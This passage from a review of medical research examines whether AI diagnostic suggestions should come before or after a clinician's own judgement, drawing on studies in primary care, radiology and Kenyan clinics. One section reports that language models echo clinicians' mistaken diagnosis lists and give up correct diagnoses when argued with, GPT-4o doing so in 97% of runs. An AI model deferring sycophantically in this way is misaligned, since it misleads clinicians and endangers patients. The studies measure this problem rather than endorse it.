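
Whenever a model received a clinician's list, its instructions told it not to mimic the clinician.

The expert list raised the models' rate of including the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and the flawed list lowered it by an average of 5.4 points. The gain is hard to interpret because a model could copy the right diagnosis from the list, and Lopez and colleagues say they can't separate copying from better reasoning. The loss is better evidence of a problem, because a model that had found the right diagnosis on its own sometimes left it out after reading a clinician's list that missed it.

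The size of the loss depended heavily on the model.

| Model | Change in how often it included the right diagnosis after a flawed list (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | −17.2 |
| GPT-5 without extra reasoning | −10.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | +0.2 |

The loss was smaller for GPT-5 when it reasoned more before answering, at 1.7 to 4.4 points for the higher settings. The chatbot in the trial by Everett and colleagues was an earlier model, from the GPT-4 family. When Lopez and colleagues reran cases from that trial on GPT-4o, the AI's list included at least three of the physician's diagnoses in 8.3% of runs with the case alone, and in 79.4% when the input also included the physician's answer. A model less influenced by the physician's answer might have given the AI-second group a more useful second opinion.

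A model that resists a clinician's mistakes may also resist her corrections. After each model had chosen a diagnosis, Lopez and colleagues argued for a different one. GPT-4o gave up a right diagnosis for a plausible wrong one in 97% of runs, and a wrong diagnosis for the right one in every run. GPT-5 with reasoning gave up a right diagnosis in only about 6% to 7% of runs, but accepted the correction of a wrong one in only 26% to 28%. GPT-4o's agreement after a discussion is therefore almost no evidence of who was right.

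GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash regained the accuracy they had lost to the flawed list when the input included a statement that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning. For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" workflow, in which the AI lists its diagnoses before anyone enters the clinician's.

"Model-first" describes what information the AI receives, so a workflow can be both model-first and AI-second. The GP could record her diagnosis where the software can't read it, let the software analyse the case, and then open its answer. Neither opinion would have influenced the other. In the AI-second workflow in the trial by Everett and colleagues, only the physician's first answer was independent, because the AI received that answer along with the case.

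No clinicians took part in the simulations by Lopez and colleagues. The simulations show that models repeat clinicians' ideas, but not how often clinicians become more confident in an idea, or act differently, after a model repeats it back to them.

### What could explain the conflict

The three experiments differed in much more than the order of the suggestion.

| | Kostopoulou and colleagues | Yin and colleagues | Everett and colleagues |
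|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the suggestion | Unranked list, 17 diagnoses on average when shown early | Advice with the AI's reasoning | Five ranked diagnoses, seven next steps and a critique |
| Clinical information | GPs had to ask for it | Already given | Already given |
| Accuracy of the suggestion | Right diagnosis always on the early list | Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | AI alone scored 87% to 90%, depending on the summary used |
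| Wrong advice included | No | Yes | Only the AI's own mistakes |
| Better order | Perhaps early | Late | Perhaps early |

The effect of timing may depend on whether the clinician still has information to gather. In a consultation, a GP who gets a late suggestion may have to question the patient again. In a written case, the answers are already in the text, so the GP only has to reread them. If so, early suggestions should have a bigger advantage in real consultations than in written cases. This fits the results of Kostopoulou and Yin, but it doesn't explain why AI-first did at least as well in the trial by Everett and colleagues, where physicians had all the information from the start.

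The accuracy of the advice could explain all three results. In an invented example, clinicians who see the AI's answer first follow it more readily. They adopt it 80% of the time when only the AI is right and 60% of the time when only they are right. Clinicians who diagnose first are more selective, adopting it 60% and 20% of the time in the same situations. Each group sees 100 cases with a very accurate AI and 100 with a less accurate one.

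| | More accurate AI | Less accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65 | 55 |
| Only the AI right | 25 | 15 |
| Only the clinician right | 5 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 15 |
| AI alone | 90% | 70% |
| Final accuracy, AI-first | 65 + 20 + 2 = 87% | 55 + 12 + 6 = 73% |
| Final accuracy, AI-second | 65 + 15 + 4 = 84% | 55 + 9 + 12 = 76% |

The clinicians score 70% alone and behave the same way in both columns, but the better order changes. Given this behaviour, AI-first is better whenever cases that only the AI gets right are more than twice as common as cases that only the clinician gets right. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI scored well above the unaided physicians, so following it readily would usually have helped. The early lists in the trial by Kostopoulou and colleagues always included the right diagnosis, so being open to them carried little risk. Yin and colleagues included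 wrong advice, which favours clinicians who can recognise it.

One of Yin's findings doesn't fit this explanation. The example assumes that clinicians who diagnose first reject more bad advice but also miss out on some good advice. In Yin's experiment, though, they benefited more from good advice that contradicted them. If that is generally true, AI-second should do better however accurate the AI is, and the results of Everett and colleagues need another explanation.

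One possible explanation is the chatbot's tendency to echo the physician, which would have weakened the second opinion that AI-second physicians received. The AI-first group got an opinion that the physician hadn't influenced. The software also failed to display its comparison of the two analyses in 10% of AI-second cases, and six AI-second physicians didn't always follow the instructions. These problems make the trial a poor test of timing alone, though it is a fair test of how that system worked in practice.

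The form of the suggestion may matter too. An unranked list of 17 diagnoses can lead a GP to consider more possibilities without favouring any of them, whereas advice that favours one diagnosis gives her something to adopt or reject. An early list therefore probably carries less risk of anchoring than an early recommendation. Case difficulty may also matter. In *The Devil's Advocate*, an experiment with 30 rehabilitation physicians who diagnosed swallowing disorders from video, late advice helped in cases of medium difficulty but could reduce accuracy in hard ones.

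No trial has isolated any of these differences. To do so, researchers would prepare the suggestions in advance, so that a clinician's answer couldn't change them, and show the same ones to a random half of participants before they make a diagnosis and to the rest afterward. They would also randomize whether the suggestion was right, whether it was a list or a single diagnosis, and whether the clinician had to ask for the clinical information. Another group would reconsider their diagnoses without any suggestion.

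Such an experiment would have to be large. Everett and colleagues calculated that they needed 225 cases to detect a 10-point difference. The number of cases required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting the 3-point difference they observed would take about 11 times as many, or 2,500, even if the experiment varied only the order.

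## The order of AI and human reading in medical imaging

A radiologist has the whole image from the start and, unlike a GP, has no patient to question. She must search the image, and she can miss a cancer because she never looked at it or because she looked and thought it harmless. AI output can reach her before, during or after that search. Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, so designers must also decide which of them sees the output and whether both still need to read.

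### Four reading arrangements

When AI acts as a "second reader" of a mammogram, the radiologist first searches the image unaided and forms an opinion. She then displays the software's marks, goes back to any marked spot she had passed over, such as a faint cluster of calcium specks that could be an early cancer, and decides whether to change her mind. Her first opinion is independent if she finishes her search before displaying the marks, but nobody can check that she did unless the system makes her record the opinion first.

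With concurrent display, the software has already circled suspicious specks when the clinician opens the image, so she doesn't judge them independently. Her reading of the rest of the image is not fully independent either, because she can see that the software flagged nothing there.

Software can also sort cases before anyone reads them. It scores each mammogram, then labels the low-scoring ones "normal", sends them to one radiologist instead of two, or removes them from the reading list. A radiologist who sees the "normal" label before opening the image already knows the software's conclusion. Hiding the score and label from her keeps her reading independent, but the software may still have sent the case to her alone.

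An AI safety net shows the radiologist nothing while she reads a mammogram. If she calls it normal but the software has rated it highly suspicious, an alert marks the suspicious area and prompts her to reconsider. This form of display on disagreement preserves an independent first reading. But it can't stop her from recalling a healthy woman for more tests, because no alert appears when she calls a mammogram suspicious.

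### Computer-aided detection in mammography: a short history

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first commercial computer-aided detection (CAD) system for mammography in 1998. Radiologists were supposed to use it as a second reader, looking at its marks only after searching the images themselves. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, began paying extra for CAD a few years later, and CAD use soon became routine in the United States.

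Large studies of computer-aided detection (CAD) in ordinary practice had disappointing results. In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported on 43 American facilities, seven of which had adopted CAD. Biopsies rose by about a fifth at those seven, but the number of cancers found did not rise significantly. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared roughly 500,000 mammograms that radiologists had read with CAD and 130,000 that they had read without it. Radiologists found about 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations both with and without CAD.

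These results concern software that predates modern image recognition and marked many harmless spots, so they are weak evidence of how accurate current systems are. They also can't establish whether the second-reader arrangement failed, because records of routine care don't show whether radiologists finished their own search before turning on the marks.

### A safety net in German breast screening

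*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of a safety net so far. The study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German screening sites. In the German programme, two radiologists read each examination independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

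The software, Vara MG, combines a safety net with sorting. It tagged 56.7% of examinations "normal", and radiologists could see the tag in their worklist before opening the images. It rated another 1.5% highly suspicious, but showed this only if the radiologist had called the examination unsuspicious. It gave no output for the rest.

The radiologist therefore sees the alert after her own first reading (AI-second) but the tag before it (AI-first). A missing tag is also informative, because in the group read with AI, radiologists found cancer in 0.13 per 1,000 tagged examinations and 15.7 per 1,000 untagged ones. A radiologist who opens an untagged examination already knows that it belongs to the riskier part of the list, so her first reading is less independent than it would be with the safety net alone.

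| What happened in the AI group | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Software rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called it unsuspicious and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed her assessment | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for tests | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts. Eisemann and colleagues say the 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. This claim may be too strong, because every examination had another reader who might have flagged some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to real cancers, and finding out will take two to three years of follow-up.

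The overall comparison is harder to interpret because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the examinations that the AI had tagged "normal", then switched to their old software for the others, partly because the old software had better zoom functions. The AI's output therefore influenced which examinations went into the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan, and gave most weight to examinations that, given their readers and AI tag, were about equally likely to be read with or without the AI viewer.

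| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with AI (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalled about as many women. The adjustment matters a great deal because recalls were clearly higher with AI in the raw counts. Eisemann and colleagues checked the adjustment in several ways, including a simulation and a placebo analysis that found no effect where there should be none, and the estimate for cancers held up. This is good evidence for an observational study, but adjustment can't replace random assignment. The authors' affiliations include Vara, the company that makes the software.

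More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, which is confined to the milk ducts and might never become invasive. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance. So the benefit to patients is uncertain even if the rise in detection is real.

In Eisemann and colleagues' study, radiologists recalled 1.2% of the women whose examinations were tagged "normal" in the AI group and 1.1% in the control group. These raw counts don't support the researchers' suggestion that automation bias from the tag may be useful because it discourages needless recalls. Radiologists found fewer cancers among tagged examinations with AI (20 in 154,891) than without it (25 in 107,164), as one would expect if the tag made them less careful. They also spent a median of 16 seconds reading tagged examinations, compared with 30 seconds for those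 with no output. But the numbers of cancers are tiny and the radiologists chose their own cases, so these findings are only a reason to investigate further.

### Sorting cases and replacing a reader

Randomised trials avoid the problem of radiologists choosing their cases. Eisemann and colleagues summarise one, MASAI, in which software sorted mammograms for reading by one radiologist or two. The cancer detection rate was 20% higher in the AI group than in the group with standard double reading, with an interval from no difference to 50% higher. The recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it. The software acted before anyone read the images, so MASAI supports a workflow that starts with AI. It can't show that this workflow is better than a safety net, because no group had one.

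Software can also replace one of the two readers. The remaining radiologist can then read without seeing its output, and any disagreement appears afterwards. In ScreenTrustCAD, which Eisemann and colleagues also summarise, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which covers 115,973 British mammograms, estimates that replacing the second reader would cut reading time by 32% and raise detection by 17.7%. These estimates come from a simulation in which no radiologist had to respond to the AI.

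The second reader may also treat an AI's opinion differently from a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had read first. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. They may have been warier of software, or its mistakes may have been easier to spot. The extra corrections didn't make up for the AI's lower specificity (79.5%, compared with 84.5% for the human first readers), and final accuracy was lower when the AI read first.

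### One step or two

Most imaging studies compare reading with AI and reading without it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared two orders of AI and human reading. Their participants were 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars, with a median of nine years' experience. Each read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave a confidence score for each finding and displayed a red flag if the score was 60% or more.

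Eleven participants used a one-step workflow, in which the AI's scores and flags appeared with the X-ray. The other eight used a two-step workflow, in which they assessed all 33 findings unaided, clicked a button to reveal the AI's output, and could then revise their answers. Between 10 and 13 other radiologists had labelled each image, and the researchers treated the majority view as correct. The researchers deliberately chose images on which those radiologists had disagreed.

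| | One-step | Two-step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that participants called present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Agreement between participants (kappa, where 1 is perfect) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
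| Mean time per image | 189 seconds | 191 seconds |
| Images on which participants found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

One-step participants agreed with the AI slightly more often than two-step participants, a statistically significant difference. To see whether the flag itself influenced them, Fogliato and colleagues compared findings just above and just below the 60% threshold. The AI's probability estimates for these findings were nearly equal, but it flagged only those above the threshold. At the threshold, the chance of calling a finding present jumped by 24 percentage points in the one-step group and 11 in the two-step group.

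Two-step participants rarely changed an answer after seeing the flags, so most of their jump probably reflects differences between the findings on either side of the line. The flag's influence on the one-step group is therefore closer to the 13-point difference than to the full 24 points, which is still substantial and good evidence of anchoring.

Anchoring was weaker for critical findings, which needed immediate care. One-step participants called 67% of flagged critical findings present, compared with 65% in the two-step group. For flagged non-critical findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that participants took more care with the critical findings. They made this comparison after seeing the results, so another experiment would have to confirm it.

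The overall accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. Only 7% of the findings were present, so a participant who ticked nothing would have scored 93%, better than both groups and just below the AI's 94%. The results split by whether the AI was right or wrong are more informative. As expected, the one-step group did a little better when the AI was right and a little worse when it was wrong, but there were too few participants to be confident in either difference. If both are real, the one-step workflow gains 2 points when the AI is right and loses 4 when it is wrong, so it would be better overall as long as the AI was wrong on less than a third of findings, well above its actual error rate of about 6%.

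The higher agreement between one-step participants also has a drawback. Two radiologists who have both followed the same flag will agree more, but screening programmes pay for two readings so that one radiologist might catch the other's mistakes.

Requiring a provisional decision did not lengthen the task. Fogliato and colleagues had expected it to, and suggest that one-step participants may have spent longer considering the AI's output. Reading speeds varied too widely to rule out a difference of a minute per image in either direction, but there was no sign of the large delay people often assume.

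Participants in the two workflows gave similar estimates of how likely a finding was, but differed in how often they wanted a colleague's opinion. When they saw a critical finding that the AI hadn't flagged, one-step participants wanted a second opinion 22% of the time and two-step participants 9%. When they and the AI both called a finding present, the figures were 1% and 3%. One-step participants thus seem to have used the AI to decide when to doubt themselves. They also rated it higher for improving their confidence (4.3 out of 7, compared with 3.0) and their speed (4.2, compared with 2.5).

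Two-step participants rarely changed their answers after seeing the AI's suggestions. They revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. Ignoring a flag on something they had already examined would often have been right, since only 52% of the findings that the AI called present were actually there. Fogliato and colleagues think that the effort of reopening a finished case also discouraged revisions. That is plausible in this experiment, where participants had to go back over a list of 33 findings, but perhaps less so when the AI serves as a safety net and points to one spot on a few images.

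### Protocols that start with the AI

*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for AI-first protocols. It reports two studies, one with 12 radiologists and 240 knee MRI cases and the other with 44 people of varying expertise who read 20 electrocardiograms. Protocols that began with the AI were more accurate than those that began with the human, and more accurate than either the humans or the AI alone. Explanations of the AI's output had no effect or made things worse, which the researchers call the "white-box paradox".

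This result conflicts with the idea that people must commit to their own judgment first to get the best from AI. It fits the small one-step advantage that Fogliato and colleagues saw when the AI was right. But a protocol can also set how opinions are combined, as well as their order. *Studying human-AI collaboration protocols* (Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza, 2021), an earlier study with 12 radiologists and knee MRI, simulated eight ways of combining the readers with two AI models. When a simulation combines opinions by rule, the rule can improve accuracy without anyone reasoning better. AI-first may well be the better order for some imaging tasks, but its advantage should depend on how often the AI is right when the reader is wrong, as it does with written cases.

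### A second reader for collapsed lungs

AI as a second reader could help most where the first reader isn't a radiologist. In Turkish emergency departments, an emergency physician usually reads the chest X-ray first. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed 231 of these physicians 20 X-rays online. Ten showed a pneumothorax (a lung collapsed by air around it), and five of those were subtle. For each X-ray, physicians said whether they saw a pneumothorax, then saw the AI's annotation and said whether they would order a CT scan.

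In the subtle cases, physicians initially answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times. After the AI marked the pneumothorax, they ordered a CT in 211 of those cases (62%). In the other 128, they didn't order one despite a correct alert, which is under-reliance. They were still far more willing than the veterinary radiologists to act on advice that came after their first answer. The physicians had less expertise in reading X-rays, a missed pneumothorax can kill, and a doctor can order a scan without admitting a mistake.

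The study's results on CT orders need more caution. The share of cases in which physicians intended to order a CT appeared to rise from 8.1% before the AI to 26.7% after it. But in the first question, only physicians who were unsure could choose a CT. Someone who recognised a pneumothorax and planned a scan all along was therefore counted as "no CT" before the AI and "CT" after it. This probably explains much of the rise from 2% to 30% in the obvious cases, which nearly everyone had already diagnosed. The two answers contradicted each other in 30% of pairs. When Cırıl and colleagues excluded those pairs, the overall rise shrank to about 5 percentage points, though it was still 18.6 points in the subtle cases.

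The study also reports that the share of subtle cases "captured" rose from 54.8% to 85.0%. A case counted as captured if the physician either saw the pneumothorax at first or ordered a CT later, so the figure could not fall. Because the AI was right on every X-ray, the study gives reasonable evidence that a correct late alert helps physicians catch diagnoses they first missed, but no evidence about the effect of a wrong one.

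### Why accurate predictions did not help radiologists

In the working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues examined how radiologists weigh an AI's prediction against what they see. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays, with or without the patient's clinical history and with or without an AI's estimate of how likely each condition was. For each condition, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers scored these answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

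Most participants saw each patient once. Another 33, in Vietnam, read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. A further 35 read 50 patients unaided and then again with the AI. In the last two groups, the researchers could compare each radiologist's judgement of the same patient with and without the AI's prediction.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they could see its estimates, their own moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy didn't improve on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced their average error by 4%, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

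The average conceals gains and losses. Radiologists did better when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when its estimate was in the middle of the range. Someone who combined evidence perfectly could never lose from having more of it, so they must have been making mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues describe these with a model of the odds that a condition is present:

final odds = (radiologist's own odds)^*d* × (strength of the AI's evidence)^*b*

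The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is if the condition is present than if it is absent. A radiologist who weighed everything correctly would give full weight to her own evidence (*d* = 1) and to the AI's (*b* = 1), counting only what the AI added to her own knowledge. In the best-fitting model, *d* was 0.87 and *b* was only 0.26, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect.

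The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. In an invented example, 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist studies a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%. The AI analyses the same shadow and puts it at 30%. Because 30% is well above 10%, the AI's prediction on its own is evidence for the condition, and it multiplies the odds by about 3.9. If the radiologist gave it full weight as separate evidence, she would end at 72%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, and leaving out a constant in their model, she ends at about 50%. This is higher than both original estimates because she has partly counted the same shadow twice.

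Underweighting alone can't explain the harm. A radiologist with *d* = 1 whose only mistake was to underweight the AI would still adjust her estimate in the right direction, though not far enough, and her decisions would be at least as good as without it. Double counting can move her estimate too far or in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues sorted their cases by how double counting should affect a radiologist's estimate, then compared radiologists' actual errors with and without AI.

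| Expected effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of cases | Change in error with AI (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Moves her the right way, but no further than it should | 24.7% | −11.1 |
| Moves her the right way, but too far | 53.8% | +3.3 |
| Moves her the wrong way | 21.5% | +4.3 |

The three changes, weighted by their shares of the cases, add up to almost exactly zero because small losses in most cases offset large improvements in the remaining quarter.

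This is why under-reliance matters as well as over-reliance. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which readers often accepted planted errors, might lead a hospital to warn its radiologists against trusting AI. But the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues already gave it too little weight, and a general warning could make them lose some of the gains in the first row. Telling them to trust it more could also backfire, because if they kept double counting, a higher weight would move the radiologist in the example from 50% towards 72%. They need to know how much the prediction adds to what they have already seen, which is harder to teach than caution or trust.

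The experiment is a limited guide to current practice. Its AI was an academic model from 2019 that gave probabilities without marking the image, and the main results cover only two broad conditions. The researchers used a few experts' shared opinion as the right answer, which can be wrong, although the results held under several other definitions. They didn't set out to compare early and late predictions, so the lack of an average gain doesn't support either order.

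Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better, hospitals should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* offers some support for this idea. It studied chest X-rays from patients who might have acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. Accuracy was 86.9% when the AI read first and passed uncertain cases to a physician, and 82.4% when the physician read first and passed uncertain cases to the AI. The AI alone was 84.7% accurate and physicians alone were 80.8% accurate. The intervals overlap, so the ranking is tentative. When the AI reads first, the physician can still make a fully independent judgement on the cases she receives, but the AI would decide up to 79% of cases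 without her.

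## Unprompted suggestions during consultations and hospital care

In most experiments so far, clinicians had agreed to work through a set of written cases or images. In live care, an unprompted suggestion competes with the patient for the clinician's attention, and she can ignore it. The timing of these suggestions varies across four kinds of system.

| System | What triggers the output | When it arrives |
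|---|---|---|
| Listening assistant | The conversation with the patient | Before the clinician commits to a diagnosis |
| AI Consult, a check on the written record | The clinician finishes a section of the record | After her entry in that section, but before later ones |
| Electrocardiogram reading | The machine records the heart's activity | Usually before the doctor looks at the trace |
| Sepsis alert | A risk score passes a threshold | Before or after anyone suspects sepsis |

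### An assistant that listens

If an AI assistant were listening while the GP questioned the man with chest pain, it would revise its list of diagnoses as he answered. It would have nothing to display until he had said something, so she might already have a first idea by then. But the list would appear well before she committed to a diagnosis, so her final judgement would not be independent.

In 2025, Cusacovich and colleagues tested such an assistant in 260 simulated consultations. Thirteen family physicians from Madrid's public health service each saw 20 patients played by a language model. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases and randomized whether the physician saw the assistant's output in each consultation. Afterwards, the physician named up to three diagnoses.

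The physician's three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after adjustment for differences between physicians and cases. The interval for this gain was 2.7 to 22.6 percentage points. The physician's first diagnosis was right in 57.0% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians' first diagnosis matched it in 56.9% of consultations with the suggestion visible and 40.4% with it hidden. The adjusted difference was 17.0 percentage points, but the interval (−2.7 to 36.8) includes zero, so the study can't establish that showing the suggestion led physicians into error.

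The published counts also allow a rough estimate of how often physicians were right in each situation, assuming that when the assistant was right, a physician's first diagnosis was correct if and only if it matched the suggestion.

| Physician's first diagnosis | AI right, hidden | AI right, visible | AI wrong, hidden | AI wrong, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 64% | 82% | 30% | 12% |
| Same as the AI's wrong suggestion | | | 40% | 57% |
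| Wrong in some other way | 36% | 18% | 30% | 31% |
| Consultations | 73 | 89 | 47 | 51 |

On these figures, a right suggestion raised accuracy by about 18 points and a wrong one lowered it by about 18, so the assistant would break even if about half its suggestions were wrong. Its leading suggestion was wrong in 38% of consultations, so it would have helped overall. But the two right-hand columns contain only 20 correct diagnoses between them, so a few different answers would change the estimate a lot.

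The assistant seemed to help most with the hardest cases. It raised top-3 accuracy by 43.9 points in the most difficult quarter of cases, while accuracy fell by 7.7 points in the easiest quarter. Chance may explain part of this pattern, because the researchers defined a case as hard if unassisted physicians had got it wrong, and on average only three unassisted physicians saw each case. If all three happened to do worse than usual, the case would count as hard and the assisted physicians would look better by comparison. Cusacovich and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the result as a hypothesis.

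Both groups also had to work without reference books, guidelines, the internet or a colleague's help, so the 12-point gain doesn't show how much the assistant would add to the resources a GP already has. The assistant ran on models from the same family as the one playing the patients, which might have made the patients' answers unusually easy for it to interpret. The authors' listed affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant. The physicians who graded the diagnoses didn't know which consultations had used the assistant, which limits how far this commercial interest could have affected the scores.

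### AI Consult: a check on what the clinician has entered

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, see most patients and make their own diagnoses. Penda's software, AI Consult, uses the language model GPT-4o to check what they write in the health record.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. The software sends the record to the model whenever the clinician leaves an important field, such as the patient's complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines. The model returns one of three colours:

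- Green means no concerns, and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, and appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical concern, and appears as a pop-up that she has to acknowledge before continuing.

A red alert on a diagnosis appears after the clinician has entered it, so that check is AI-second. But an alert on her notes can influence a diagnosis she hasn't made yet. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri first thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. While she could still examine him, she got a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

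Penda arrived at this timing by trial and error. It first considered checking the record only when clinicians sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. But by then they had often explained the next steps to the patient and were uncomfortable taking them back. This supports Kostopoulou's view that late advice is harder to use in a consultation, although the difficulty here was social as well as mental.

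An earlier version gave feedback only when the clinician clicked a button. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians used that version in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations over three months in 2024. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) attributes its limited uptake to clinicians having to interrupt the visit to ask for help. Still, they requested its advice far more often than the junior doctors in the Isabel trial did. Clinicians can evidently be willing to request suggestions, at least when the button is inside software they already have open.

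### The quality-improvement study

Korom and colleagues studied the automatic version from January to April 2025. Penda randomly assigned half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to use it. For the others, the software ran in the background and displayed nothing. The study reports 39,849 visits, though its two groups add up to 39,579, probably because someone transposed two digits.

A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, read the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits and marked the errors. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from roughly 57% to 49%.

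Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison between clinicians who chose the tool and those who didn't. But the physicians judged the written record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Part of the improvement could therefore be in the notes rather than the care, since a clinician who examined a child properly but wrote little might appear to have made an error.

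The physicians also agreed only modestly about what counted as an error. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on diagnostic errors was 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement would tend to hide a benefit rather than create one, but it makes the absolute error rates uncertain.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis and reporting. It also advised on the tool's development and selected the physicians who rated the records, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper. These interests made an independent trial more important, though they don't make the result wrong.

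### How responses to red alerts changed

At first, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. Penda measured the share of visits "left in red", in which the last check on at least one part of the record was still red. It could measure the same share for clinicians without the tool because the software ran hidden during their visits.

| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Visits left in red, start of the study | 35–40% | 35–40% |
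| Visits left in red, end of the study | 20% | 40% |
| Visits with a red result on a first check, start | 45% | 45–50% |
| Visits with a red result on a first check, end | 35% | 45–50% |

The alerts initially made little difference to the final record, even though clinicians were supposed to acknowledge them. Some clinicians didn't see them because the software was slow or unreliable. Others wrote up the visit after the patient had gone to collect medicines, when it was too late to act. According to OpenAI, some also didn't realise how important red alerts were.

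In March, Penda began actively promoting the tool. Experienced users coached their colleagues, managers recognised clinics that used it well, and each clinician learned how her left-in-red rate compared with her peers'. The rate then fell by about half. The reduction in diagnostic errors was also larger than in the first month (16% compared with 6%), but the intervals overlap. Penda had also made the software faster and more reliable by then, so the coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

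Fewer visits now had an initial red result, which also lowered the number left in red. Dividing the final rate by the initial rate suggests that clinicians with the tool left roughly 80% to 90% of such visits unresolved at the start and a little under 60% at the end. This estimate is approximate because a later check can turn red even if the first one wasn't.

The physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the last check on the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. Clinicians who kept a diagnosis despite a red alert were therefore right about half the time, by the panel's standards. The green figure may be more worrying, because a clinician who treats the tick as approval could make an omission error by no longer looking for the mistake that remains in one visit in five.

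A young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died during the study after seeing a clinician who didn't have the tool. The software had produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, which were hidden from the clinician but might have helped. In the group with AI Consult, an infant with low oxygen levels died although the software had recommended oxygen. This happened early in the study, when alerts did not always appear, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the recommendation. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm.

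### The trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of whether AI Consult helps patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned referral to a higher level of care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

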